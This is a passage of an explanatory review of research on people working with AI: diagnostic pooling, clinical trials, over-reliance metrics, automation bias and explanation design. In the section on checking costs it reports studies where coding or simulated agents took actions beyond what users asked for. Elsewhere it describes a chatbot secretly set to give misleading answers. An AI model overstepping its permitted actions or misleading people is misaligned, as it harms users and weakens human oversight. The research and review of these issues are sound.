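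People scored higher with AI than without it, whether they were better or worse than the AI. Where the person was better, the 0.46 is also the gain over working alone. Where the AI was better, that gain was larger, at 0.74, but people working with the AI still scored well below the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Who makes the final decision may also explain part of the result. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made it after seeing the AI's output. Favouring their own answer does little harm when the person is better at the task than the AI, but a lot when the person is worse. The pooled results can't separate these explanations.

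The 0.19 for creative tasks, which people often report as evidence of synergy, rests on only 34 results, and its interval includes zero. The difference between creative tasks and choices between options was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks was not. The paper's abstract mentions "significantly greater gains" on creative tasks, which a quick reader could take to mean that the gains themselves were significant. Creative work may well suit partnership, because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine filling-in to the AI, but few experiments on creative work had measured how well the AI did alone.

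Sampling error could explain only about 2% of the variation in the synergy results, so the average of −0.23 is a poor guide to how any particular doctor and system would do together. The augmentation figure may be too high, because there were signs that studies showing a gain over the person alone were more likely to be published. Most of these experiments used systems older than today's chat models, although the later analysis of 420 papers on generative AI found the same average pattern.

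### Whether people had a chance to learn

Participants in these experiments rarely had the chance to learn some of a system's weaknesses, as a doctor does after working with one for a year. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical study consisted of a single session with 30 items, no practice and no feedback on which answers had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

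Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. The estimate for synergy was +0.30 with explanations and feedback, and −0.31 with explanations alone. Explanations may only make answers more persuasive until people can check which explanations go with correct answers. After feedback on ten cases, a doctor might notice that the system is usually wrong when it cites the edge of the image.

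The evidence for the positive effect is weak. The +0.30 comes from 24 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. The −0.31 comes from 148 results, and its interval excludes zero. The comparison is also only correlational. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback to participants, so studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked each of the other characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the direction of the effect held, but they still call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

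Their criticism of the older experiments is convincing even without the +0.30. A person who has never learned whether the AI was right can hardly know when to override it, so a single session may understate what an experienced pair could do. But feedback in real work is often slow. A doctor may not learn for a year that a scan contained a tumour, and may never learn that some biopsies were unnecessary. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that people learn badly from delayed or noisy feedback.

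### Pooling diagnoses without a conversation

A formula can combine a doctor's judgement with an AI's even if the two never communicate. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, a study led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. They took 2,133 written medical cases from an online platform, along with 40,762 sets of diagnoses that doctors had entered there. They gave the same cases to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all of which are now old.

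Each model listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, and doctors listed one or more. A diagnosis earned a full point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The formula multiplied these points by a weight reflecting how accurate the source had been on other cases, then added up the results for each diagnosis.

Suppose one doctor and two models each have a weight of 1. The doctor lists pneumonia first, one model lists heart failure first, and the other lists bronchitis first. All three put a blood clot in the lung second. The clot gets $0.5+0.5+0.5=1.5$ points and each of the other diagnoses gets 1, so the formula picks a diagnosis that none of them ranked first.

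The five models combined did better than 85% of the doctors. Even so, adding one doctor's list to any single model improved its accuracy. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, an individual doctor named it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five doctors did so more than half the time. When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they seldom put the same wrong diagnosis first, though models were more likely to make the same mistakes as each other. Combining a doctor's list with a model's therefore tended to add more support to the right diagnosis than to any one wrong diagnosis.

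These results show a limited kind of synergy. The gain was smallest for the best model. The platform's editors may also have favoured instructive cases over very common or very rare ones, and Zöller and colleagues treat the improvement as an upper limit on what clinics could expect. Most importantly, no doctor in the study had to decide whether to believe a model. The results show that a formula can use the different information in doctors' and models' answers, but not that a doctor talking to a model would use it equally well.

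Conversation can destroy some of that information. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse mathematically what happens when people treat an AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know, although both rest partly on the same evidence. Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia because the notes mention a fever and a cough. The AI reads the same notes and also suggests pneumonia. The doctor has learned little, but may feel much surer because the fever and cough have been counted twice.

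### Doctors working with a model

Trials in which doctors use a model directly have been less encouraging than the pooled diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without had 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

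The trial prompted a redesign, which Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). Seventy American doctors worked on the same cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. The doctor and the AI each wrote an assessment. The AI then produced a table of where they agreed and disagreed, with a criticism of every diagnosis, and the doctor could discuss it before giving a final answer. Some doctors saw the AI's assessment first, and others had to commit to their own before seeing it.

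Doctors using only ordinary resources averaged 75%. With the AI, they averaged 85% if it gave its opinion first and 82% if it gave its opinion second. The AI alone averaged 87% (the 90% in the paper's abstract is the median), so the trial found clear augmentation and no synergy. The gap between the doctors with AI and the AI alone was not statistically significant, but the comparison included only 30 of the AI's own answers, so the trial can't rule out a modest difference either way.

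Both scores with AI are well above the 76% in the earlier trial, and Everett and colleagues credit the new design. Experience with AI may also account for some of the improvement, since about a third of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one.

The AI was as suggestible as people are, despite instructions to form its own view even when the doctor had gone first. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when the AI had already seen them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. A second opinion that repeats the first does little to catch errors, and a doctor who doesn't know about the copying will probably find the agreement reassuring.

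Seeing the AI's assessment also made some answers worse. Among doctors who had answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. All of these were written cases with the relevant facts already collected. In a clinic, a doctor also has to decide what to ask and examine, so a person may have more to contribute.

Several other recent studies report how much doctors or students improved with a model:

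- In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students took part in a randomised trial. Those with a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, and those without did so 32.4% of the time.
- In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 doctors diagnosed 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. They saw the same cases twice, which may have helped.
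- In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, doctors who got a model's standard answer scored 5.0 points higher than those without advice. Doctors who got a list of possible diagnoses scored 2.5 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

These figures measure augmentation. The students' rise from 32.4% to 77.5% could have come from reasoning with the model or from just copying its answer. Only a comparison with the model's own score on the same cases could show whether the students added anything.

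### New products at Procter & Gamble

People may be able to contribute more when a task has no single right answer. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a 2024 field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. During a one-day workshop, 791 employees developed ideas for real problems in their own business units. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs of one person from research and one from the commercial side. About half of the individuals and pairs had an assistant built on GPT-4. Expert judges then rated the proposals without knowing who had produced them or how.

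Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. A person with AI did about as well as two colleagues without it. Adding a colleague to a person who already had AI made almost no difference to the average score, but it did seem to help produce the very best work. About 15% of proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 6% from people working alone without AI.

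The experiment can't show synergy, despite the partnership suggested by the paper's title, because nobody had the AI write proposals by itself. Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final version. An AI working alone might have done nearly as well, or much worse without the employees' knowledge of their products. The research team argues that AI took over some of what a colleague normally provides, which is a claim about replacing a human teammate and leaves open whether the company still needs the remaining human.

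People working with AI could have contributed more by choosing better between ideas. Everyone produced five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, while participants with AI did so only about 37% of the time. The proposals made with AI were still better because the AI had improved all five ideas. The research team suggests that the assistant's agreeable replies may have weakened people's judgement, or that people may have understood ideas less well when they hadn't worked them out themselves. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

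Proposals written with AI were also more similar to one another in content. This hardly matters for one team, but it could reduce the variety that makes combining judgements worthwhile, such as when a company wants 100 teams to explore different directions or a hospital wants a second doctor to catch the first one's mistakes.

### When the AI is the stronger member

In the picture experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, a person could still improve on networks that were more accurate than the person. But a better AI leaves a person less to add, as in the earlier example of the doctor correcting an AI's readings. The table below shows how quickly the person's contribution shrinks as the AI improves, if the person stays at the 81% accuracy from the bird task and errors are again independent. The last column shows how often the pair must pick the right answer, when exactly one of them has it,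 to match the better member alone.

| AI alone | Illustrative ceiling | Largest possible gain over the better member | Correct picks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 95% | 14 points | 61% |
| 90% | 98% | 8 points | 68% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 0.8 points | 96% |

If people still picked correctly about 86% of the time, as they did on the birds, they would raise an AI's accuracy from 90% to about 95%, but lower that of a 99% accurate AI to about 97%.

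Trials that report only augmentation, the doctor's improvement over working unaided, will not show this change. A doctor gains more by following a better AI, so augmentation keeps growing even after the doctor has begun to make the combined score lower than the AI's own. A hospital deciding whether to keep the doctor on every case needs the AI's score without the doctor as well as the doctor's score without the AI.

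Pooling opinions by formula should remain useful for longer than giving the person the last word. A formula can reduce the weight given to a doctor's opinion to a tenth, or to nothing, based on the evidence from past cases. A doctor with the final say would find it hard to discount their own opinion that much. But with pooling, a hospital might pay for thousands of extra readings to correct a handful. Zöller and colleagues mention that it would be cheaper to get another doctor's opinion only when the first doctor disagrees with the models or isn't confident.

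Another possibility is to divide the work in advance, so that the person and the AI each do only the parts they are better at. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that tested this. The average synergy was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the approach could help a lot or do some harm. As AI improves, there may also be fewer parts left for the person to do.

People are most likely to add something when they know things the AI doesn't, as the holidaymaker did. In most of the medical experiments, however, the doctor and the model had the same page of text. This allows a fair comparison of their reasoning, but it removes one of the main reasons for using both.

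Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. In an invented example, an AI alone makes 10 errors in 100 scans, three of them missed tumours and seven false alarms. With a doctor, the errors rise to 12, but only one is a missed tumour and 11 are false alarms. If a missed tumour does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the AI alone causes $3 \times 20 + 7 = 67$ units of harm and the pair causes $1 \times 20 + 11 = 31$. Vaccaro and colleagues make the general point that it can be worth keeping people who lower average accuracy if they prevent rare and very harmful errors. The hospital would have to measure whether a particular doctor does so.

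## When people rely too much on AI advice

A doctor can correct an AI's errors by rejecting its wrong readings, or add new errors by rejecting its correct ones. The doctor's final accuracy doesn't show which of the AI's readings the doctor accepted, because accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice can both lead to a wrong reading.

### Counting the overrides

Suppose an AI gives a yes or no for each of 100 scans, and a doctor makes the final decision. The AI is right on 80 scans. The doctor follows 72 of its 80 right answers and 15 of its 20 wrong ones.

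| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor follows** | 72 (correct) | 15 (over-reliance) | 87 |
| **Doctor overrides** | 8 (under-reliance) | 5 (correct) | 13 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one always gives the right one, so the doctor scores 72 + 5 = 77, while the AI alone would have scored 80. The doctor's 13 overrides corrected 5 errors and created 8. Overriding raises the score only if it corrects more errors than it creates.

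The doctor accepted 75% of the AI's wrong advice and rejected 10% of its right advice, but would have scored better by accepting all of it. The AI is right so often that rejecting even this small share of its right advice caused more mistakes than rejecting some of its wrong advice prevented. Researchers usually report the two kinds of mistake as rates, which make the doctor look far too trusting, and accepting everything would have raised the over-reliance rate to 100%.

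Following a better adviser can therefore be rational even when the advice turns out to be wrong. If the doctor would get 70 scans right unaided and cannot tell which of the AI's readings are mistaken, the best policy is to accept every reading, including the 20 errors. The doctor can be blamed for accepting an error only if something about the scan should have revealed it.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

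In published experiments, too, people working with an AI do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more, yet by the usual definition most of their mistakes count as over-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

As in some of the experiments described earlier, Guo and colleagues count only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The reliance level is the share of these cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer. They compare it with the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always picks the answer more likely to be right.

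Suppose the doctor first read the scans alone, got 70 right, and disagreed with the AI on 30. The AI was right on 20 of those 30 and the doctor on 10. The doctor then sided with the AI on 17 of them, 12 where it was right and 5 where it was wrong. A doctor who always knew which of them was right would have sided with the AI on 20 and scored 90. By this measure, the doctor relied on the AI slightly too little, despite accepting three-quarters of its errors, including the 10 they both made.

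The best score anyone could reach while siding with the AI exactly 17 times is 87. Call the ideal score $R$, the better of the two scores alone $R_0$, the best score at the doctor's own reliance level $R^m$, and the doctor's actual score $B$. Guo and colleagues define two losses:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R-R^m}{R-R_0} = \frac{90-87}{90-80} = 0.3$$

$$\text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m-B}{R-R_0} = \frac{87-77}{90-80} = 1.0$$

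The doctor lost 3 points by siding with the AI too rarely and 10 by siding with it on the wrong scans. The ideal score of 90 is optimistic, because reaching it requires every scan to contain enough clues to show whether the doctor or the AI is right. Guo and colleagues also used such an upper bound, but they checked their conclusions against a more conservative one.

They applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely too much on the AI. People did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so making people more suspicious of all its advice would hardly have helped.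 In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also considering the participants' answers.

### Three experiments with a misleading chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people a chatbot that was set up to sometimes give wrong answers. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants, including a small extra online sample, answered seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

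Participants could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, the 121 people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. The 238 with access to it got 71.0% right when its answer was right, which was 25 points higher, and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, which was about 14 points lower (15 in the abstract).

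People opened the chat on only slightly more than half of the puzzles, and these averages include the puzzles on which they didn't. When they consulted it, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 out of 100, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who faced more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

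The second experiment added a time limit for some participants. In the third, which had 450 participants, some were offered 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and were told immediately whether they were right. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. Because the same people got both the rewards and the feedback, the experiment can't show which helped.

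| Share of puzzles answered correctly | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, without rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with both | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Even with rewards and feedback, people did much worse when the AI was wrong than on the one puzzle they had to solve without it. The gap was about 19 points, compared with 12 for people who got neither, because rewards and feedback improved unaided answers more than they helped people resist bad advice. People were about as confident when the AI had been wrong as when it had been right.

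Across all three of the paper's experiments combined, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it in 73.2% of cases, overrode it and answered correctly in 19.7%, and overrode it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%. The 19.7% figure is a share of those cases, not the share of participants who resisted the chatbot.

Shaw and Nave call following the wrong answers "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer without really examining it. But they didn't measure how much thought people put into their answers. The chatbot's wrong answer was also the intuitive one, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. Some of the people who followed the chatbot would therefore have made the same mistake without it, which makes the 14-point drop a better measure of the harm than the 79.8%.

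People with the chatbot also did slightly better overall, averaging about 51% (the mean of 71.0% and 31.5%) against 45.8% for people without it. If people reacted the same way to a chatbot of any quality, having one would raise accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Most chatbots can easily do that, which helps explain why people get into the habit of following them.

### The price of checking

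In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua offers a simple model of when people will check AI advice. A correct decision is worth 1 to the person. Checking a case takes effort, measured as $C$ on the same scale, and always reveals the right answer. People will check only if their chance of being wrong without checking is greater than $C$.

Let $C$ be 0.1, and suppose the AI gives no hint about which of its answers are wrong. If it is wrong on 25 cases in 100, the person checks them all and makes no errors. If a better AI is wrong on 8 in 100, the person checks nothing, and all 8 errors get through. The person has chosen sensibly, since checking all 100 cases would have been as bad for them as 10 errors and would have prevented only 8. But an employer or a patient who suffers from the errors but doesn't do the checking might prefer the worse AI.

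People supervising coding agents face the effort of checking many times a day. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with such agents and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking them, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains, and a user can check that only by reading the script. The reports all describe problems, so they can't show how often automatic approval causes trouble.

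Fewer approval prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another had a model review them. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

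People in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them later. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. The group that reviewed every action saw more prompts, 18 compared with about 11, but blocked 20 percentage points more of the overreach, so fatigue from too many prompts can't easily explain the third group's lower rate. The groups differed in several ways, so the cause is uncertain, but people who have already written rules may feel that they have dealt with the risk.

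Experienced software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) varied how closely they monitored agents depending on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had.

### Advice that is usually right

The rarer an AI's errors are, the longer it takes to find each one. If checking a scan takes three minutes and the AI is wrong on one scan in five, a doctor who checks every scan will find an error every 15 minutes on average, but if the AI is wrong on one scan in 100, finding an error will take five hours.

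Dell'Acqua tested whether better advice makes people try less. He hired 181 professional recruiters to read 44 job applications each and decide whether each candidate's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. The applications used data from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew the candidates' actual ability. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had an AI that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback. On the other 32, recruiters with the 85% AI followed it more often and spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI.

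Recruiters with the stronger AI don't seem to have made better decisions than those with the weaker one. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one. The difference between the two AI groups was statistically significant only on a second measure, which weighted each decision by the recruiter's stated confidence. Dell'Acqua found that both AI groups did better on average than recruiters working alone, contrary to Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with the stronger AI did worse than those with none.

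Collins thinks the recruiters weren't "asleep enough", meaning that they overrode the stronger AI too often. Anyone who had accepted all its recommendations would have scored 85%. The recruiters scored about 74%, so their overrides must have created roughly 11 more errors per 100 applications than they corrected. Both readings of the experiment can be true, since recruiters can put in less effort with a stronger AI and still override it too often.

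Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions said the stronger AI performed "very well" and the weaker one "well", so the wording may have mattered more than the percentages. He is more confident about the effects on time and effort, which are the results that support Dell'Acqua's model.

Reduced effort can take the form of automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's suggestion replace one's own search for evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to research on aviation. Measuring where people look is a more direct test of reduced searching than counting wrong answers, since a person may search thoroughly and still be persuaded. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which the AI sometimes wrongly gave a mammogram the all-clear. The median share of cancers that readers detected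 fell from 71% to 39%, and their eyes settled on these cases less often and for less time.

### Time pressure, fluency and trust

Time pressure clearly harms people's own thinking, but the evidence that it makes them follow bad advice is weaker. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 485 people answered the puzzles, and about half had only 30 seconds for each. Without AI, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. Pooled data from all three experiments suggested that time pressure made people more likely to follow a wrong answer than to correct it, but the estimate was very imprecise, and running out of time counted as an error.

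The quality of the AI matters a great deal to someone in a hurry. Among people with a time limit who used the chatbot at least twice, 71.3% of puzzle answers were correct when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. People who rarely or never used it got 34.0% right. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so some of this difference may reflect differences between the people in each group.

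Fluent, confident output may also encourage over-reliance, because a polished wrong answer contains few signs of error. This is plausible but has little direct evidence behind it, and *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested it directly. Shaw and Nave's chatbot presented its wrong answers confidently, but nobody in the experiments received the same answers in a hesitant tone. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) made AI advice more human-like. People found it more useful on some tasks but didn't, on average, conform to it more. The study varied the AI's personality rather than its confidence, so confident output could still encourage over-reliance.

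Trust is more strongly linked to over-reliance. In the pooled puzzle experiments, people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about four times the odds of following a wrong answer instead of correcting it. But Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot might have increased the trust people reported. People who enjoy effortful thinking, or who did well on a short intelligence test, were less likely to follow a wrong answer.

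### Whether expertise protects people

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used novices. Most of this research therefore provides little evidence about experts, although radiology is an exception.

In the experiment with 27 radiologists described earlier, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced readers, though less than inexperienced ones. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports that the moderately experienced readers got only 24.8% of mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong, about 5 points more than the inexperienced readers. Inexperienced readers were also the most easily swayed by suggestions that overstated the risk of cancer. Everyone saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the study can compare good advice with bad advice but can't show how well the same readers would have done with no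 advice.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's blood vessels, with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers' "unremarkable" ratings fell from 19 out of 30 to 7. Moderately experienced readers' fell from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers' stayed at 19. The result for the most experienced readers is encouraging, but with only about three readers in each group, it is far from proof that experts are immune to automation bias.

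The two studies' results may differ because of the type of advice. A false alarm points to a particular spot, which an expert can examine and dismiss. A suggested risk category for a whole mammogram is harder to check, and a false all-clear gives the reader no particular spot to examine.

People can also follow wrong AI advice even when they recognise the right answer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave radiology trainees wrong risk estimates for breast images in a simulation. When trainees classified an image correctly, they still changed what they would do for the patient to match the AI's mistake 19.4% of the time. A study that scored only the classification would have missed this. Perhaps the trainees felt more certain about what they saw than about what should happen next.

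In Dell'Acqua's study, experienced recruiters did better than less experienced ones with the 75% accurate AI, but worse with the 85% accurate AI and the perfect one. They were more willing to rely on their own judgement, which helps only when it corrects more mistakes than it introduces.

### More than one AI adviser

Tsuchiya and Baba studied how advice from different numbers of AIs affected the predictions of 260 people in Japan. Depending on the group, participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. Participants were right about 64% of the time before seeing advice, and each AI was right 70% of the time. On the income and dating tasks, participants' final answers were better with three AIs than with one, but five brought no further gain.

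Participants often followed unanimous advice even when it was wrong. On the income task, when all three AIs were wrong and the participant had started with the right answer, the participant kept it only 21% of the time. This rose to 60% if one AI dissented from the wrong majority. But dissent also made people less likely to accept correct advice. When the majority was right and the participant had started out wrong, people switched 90% of the time if the AIs were unanimous and only 46% if one of them disagreed. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. One dissenter therefore reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, and it didn't make people more accurate overall in the cases where they had initially disagreed with the majority. With five AIs split three to two, advice no longer improved accuracy.

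Giving more weight to unanimous advice is sensible if the advisers make different mistakes, but the advisers in Tsuchiya and Baba's study were all simple models trained on the same data for a given task. A person who sees three AIs agree sees three votes, even though their agreement may be much weaker evidence than three independent opinions.

### Rejecting good advice

Under-reliance gets less attention, perhaps because a person who ignores good advice looks independent. It was common in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment. When a single AI was right and a participant's first answer was wrong, participants switched to the AI's answer 59% of the time on the income task, 42% on dating and 36% on reoffending. Some said they couldn't let an AI take responsibility for a judgement about a defendant, which is a respectable reason to decide for themselves but doesn't make their answers more accurate.

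*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a paper from several radiology societies, discusses automation bias alongside what radiologists call algorithmic aversion, the habit of rejecting a machine's advice. The same person can show both. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers accepted most of the AI's wrong suggestions but also misread about a fifth of the mammograms when its suggestion was right.

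People can also miss good advice by never asking for it, which a table of followed and overridden answers leaves out. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people got 29% of the puzzles wrong when the chatbot would have given them the right answer. Since those who consulted it nearly always followed correct advice, most of these errors must have come from people who didn't ask. Their choice may still have been reasonable, because the chatbot was wrong half the time and they couldn't tell when.

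Dell'Acqua's model overstates the benefit of distrusting AI because it assumes that checking always works. In the model, people who underrate the AI check more often and so make fewer errors. But real checks can fail, as they did when the recruiters with the perfect AI overrode some of its recommendations and were wrong every time.

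## Which designs reduce over-reliance

Simply making people warier of AI could replace over-reliance with under-reliance, so designers need a more selective approach. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts most attempts into two types. Some push people to weigh the evidence themselves, while others help them judge how reliable the AI is by explaining its answers or stating its confidence. A developer can also divide the work so that people decide only the cases they are likely to handle better than the AI.

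Suppose a doctor has to sign a discharge report that an AI drafted from the patient's notes. One of the report's 40 statements gives the wrong dose of a drug, and the report leaves out an allergy. The doctor could find both mistakes by rewriting the report from the notes, but then the AI would have saved no time.

### Explanations

An AI's explanations could help people notice when its reasons are bad, but early studies don't establish that they do. People who saw explanations did better than people working alone. However, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI alone did even better, so the explanations might have helped just by persuading people to follow it.

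They therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer the law-school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%. Also highlighting the words behind the answer brought no further gain (88%).

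On the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Explanations written by experts didn't significantly improve accuracy either. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining a second possible answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those items, but their accuracy didn't improve because they still had to work out which answers to reject.

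Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that whether explanations reduce over-reliance depends on how much work they save. A person can accept the AI's advice, check it or solve the problem alone, and will tend to choose whichever seems to offer the most benefit for the effort. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so it gave people no new reason to check the advice.

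Adding the option of solving the problem alone to Dell'Acqua's model of checking shows how this works, here with invented numbers. Let $v$ be the value of a right answer, $q$ the chance that the AI is wrong, $k$ the effort of checking its answer and $s$ the effort of solving the problem alone. If checking and solving always succeed, the person compares three costs:

$$\text{accept: } qv \qquad \text{check: } k \qquad \text{solve: } s$$

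Let $v = 10$ and $q = 0.2$, so that accepting costs 2 on average.

- On an easy problem, $s = 1$. People solve it themselves, and an explanation changes little.
- On a hard problem, $s = 6$. Without an explanation, checking means solving, so people accept the answer.
- A clear explanation of the hard problem reduces $k$ to 1.5, and people check.
- A clumsy explanation reduces $k$ only to 5, and people still accept.
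- If a right answer becomes worth 40, accepting costs 8, and even the clumsy explanation is worth using.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 people, who had to pick a maze's true exit from four options. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. On the largest mazes, highlighting the AI's route reduced over-reliance, but it had no clear effect on small and medium ones. Writing the route out in words ("left, up, right") worked no better than giving no explanation. People also accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

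One version of the maze task turned the AI's route blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. But explanations are unusually easy to check in a maze. Whenever the simulated AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the route would find the mistake. A chat model can give a plausible argument for a wrong answer without an error that is so easy to see.

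### Sources, contradictions and stated doubt

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions with two possible answers, along with replies from a fictitious chatbot that was wrong half the time. Some replies included an explanation, some had three clickable sources, and some had both.

| What the chatbot showed | People followed right answers | People followed wrong answers |
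|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so wrong answers were often more convincing than right ones. Explanations again made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources helped people tell the two apart, though people who saw sources still followed more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

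The best design depends on how often the chatbot is right. When it was right 50% of the time, people were most accurate with sources and no explanation, at about 53%, compared with 48% with an explanation and no sources. If people responded the same way to a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be 72% with the explanation alone, 69% with sources alone, and 74% with both. A persuasive design can therefore raise accuracy when the AI is good while making its remaining errors harder to catch.

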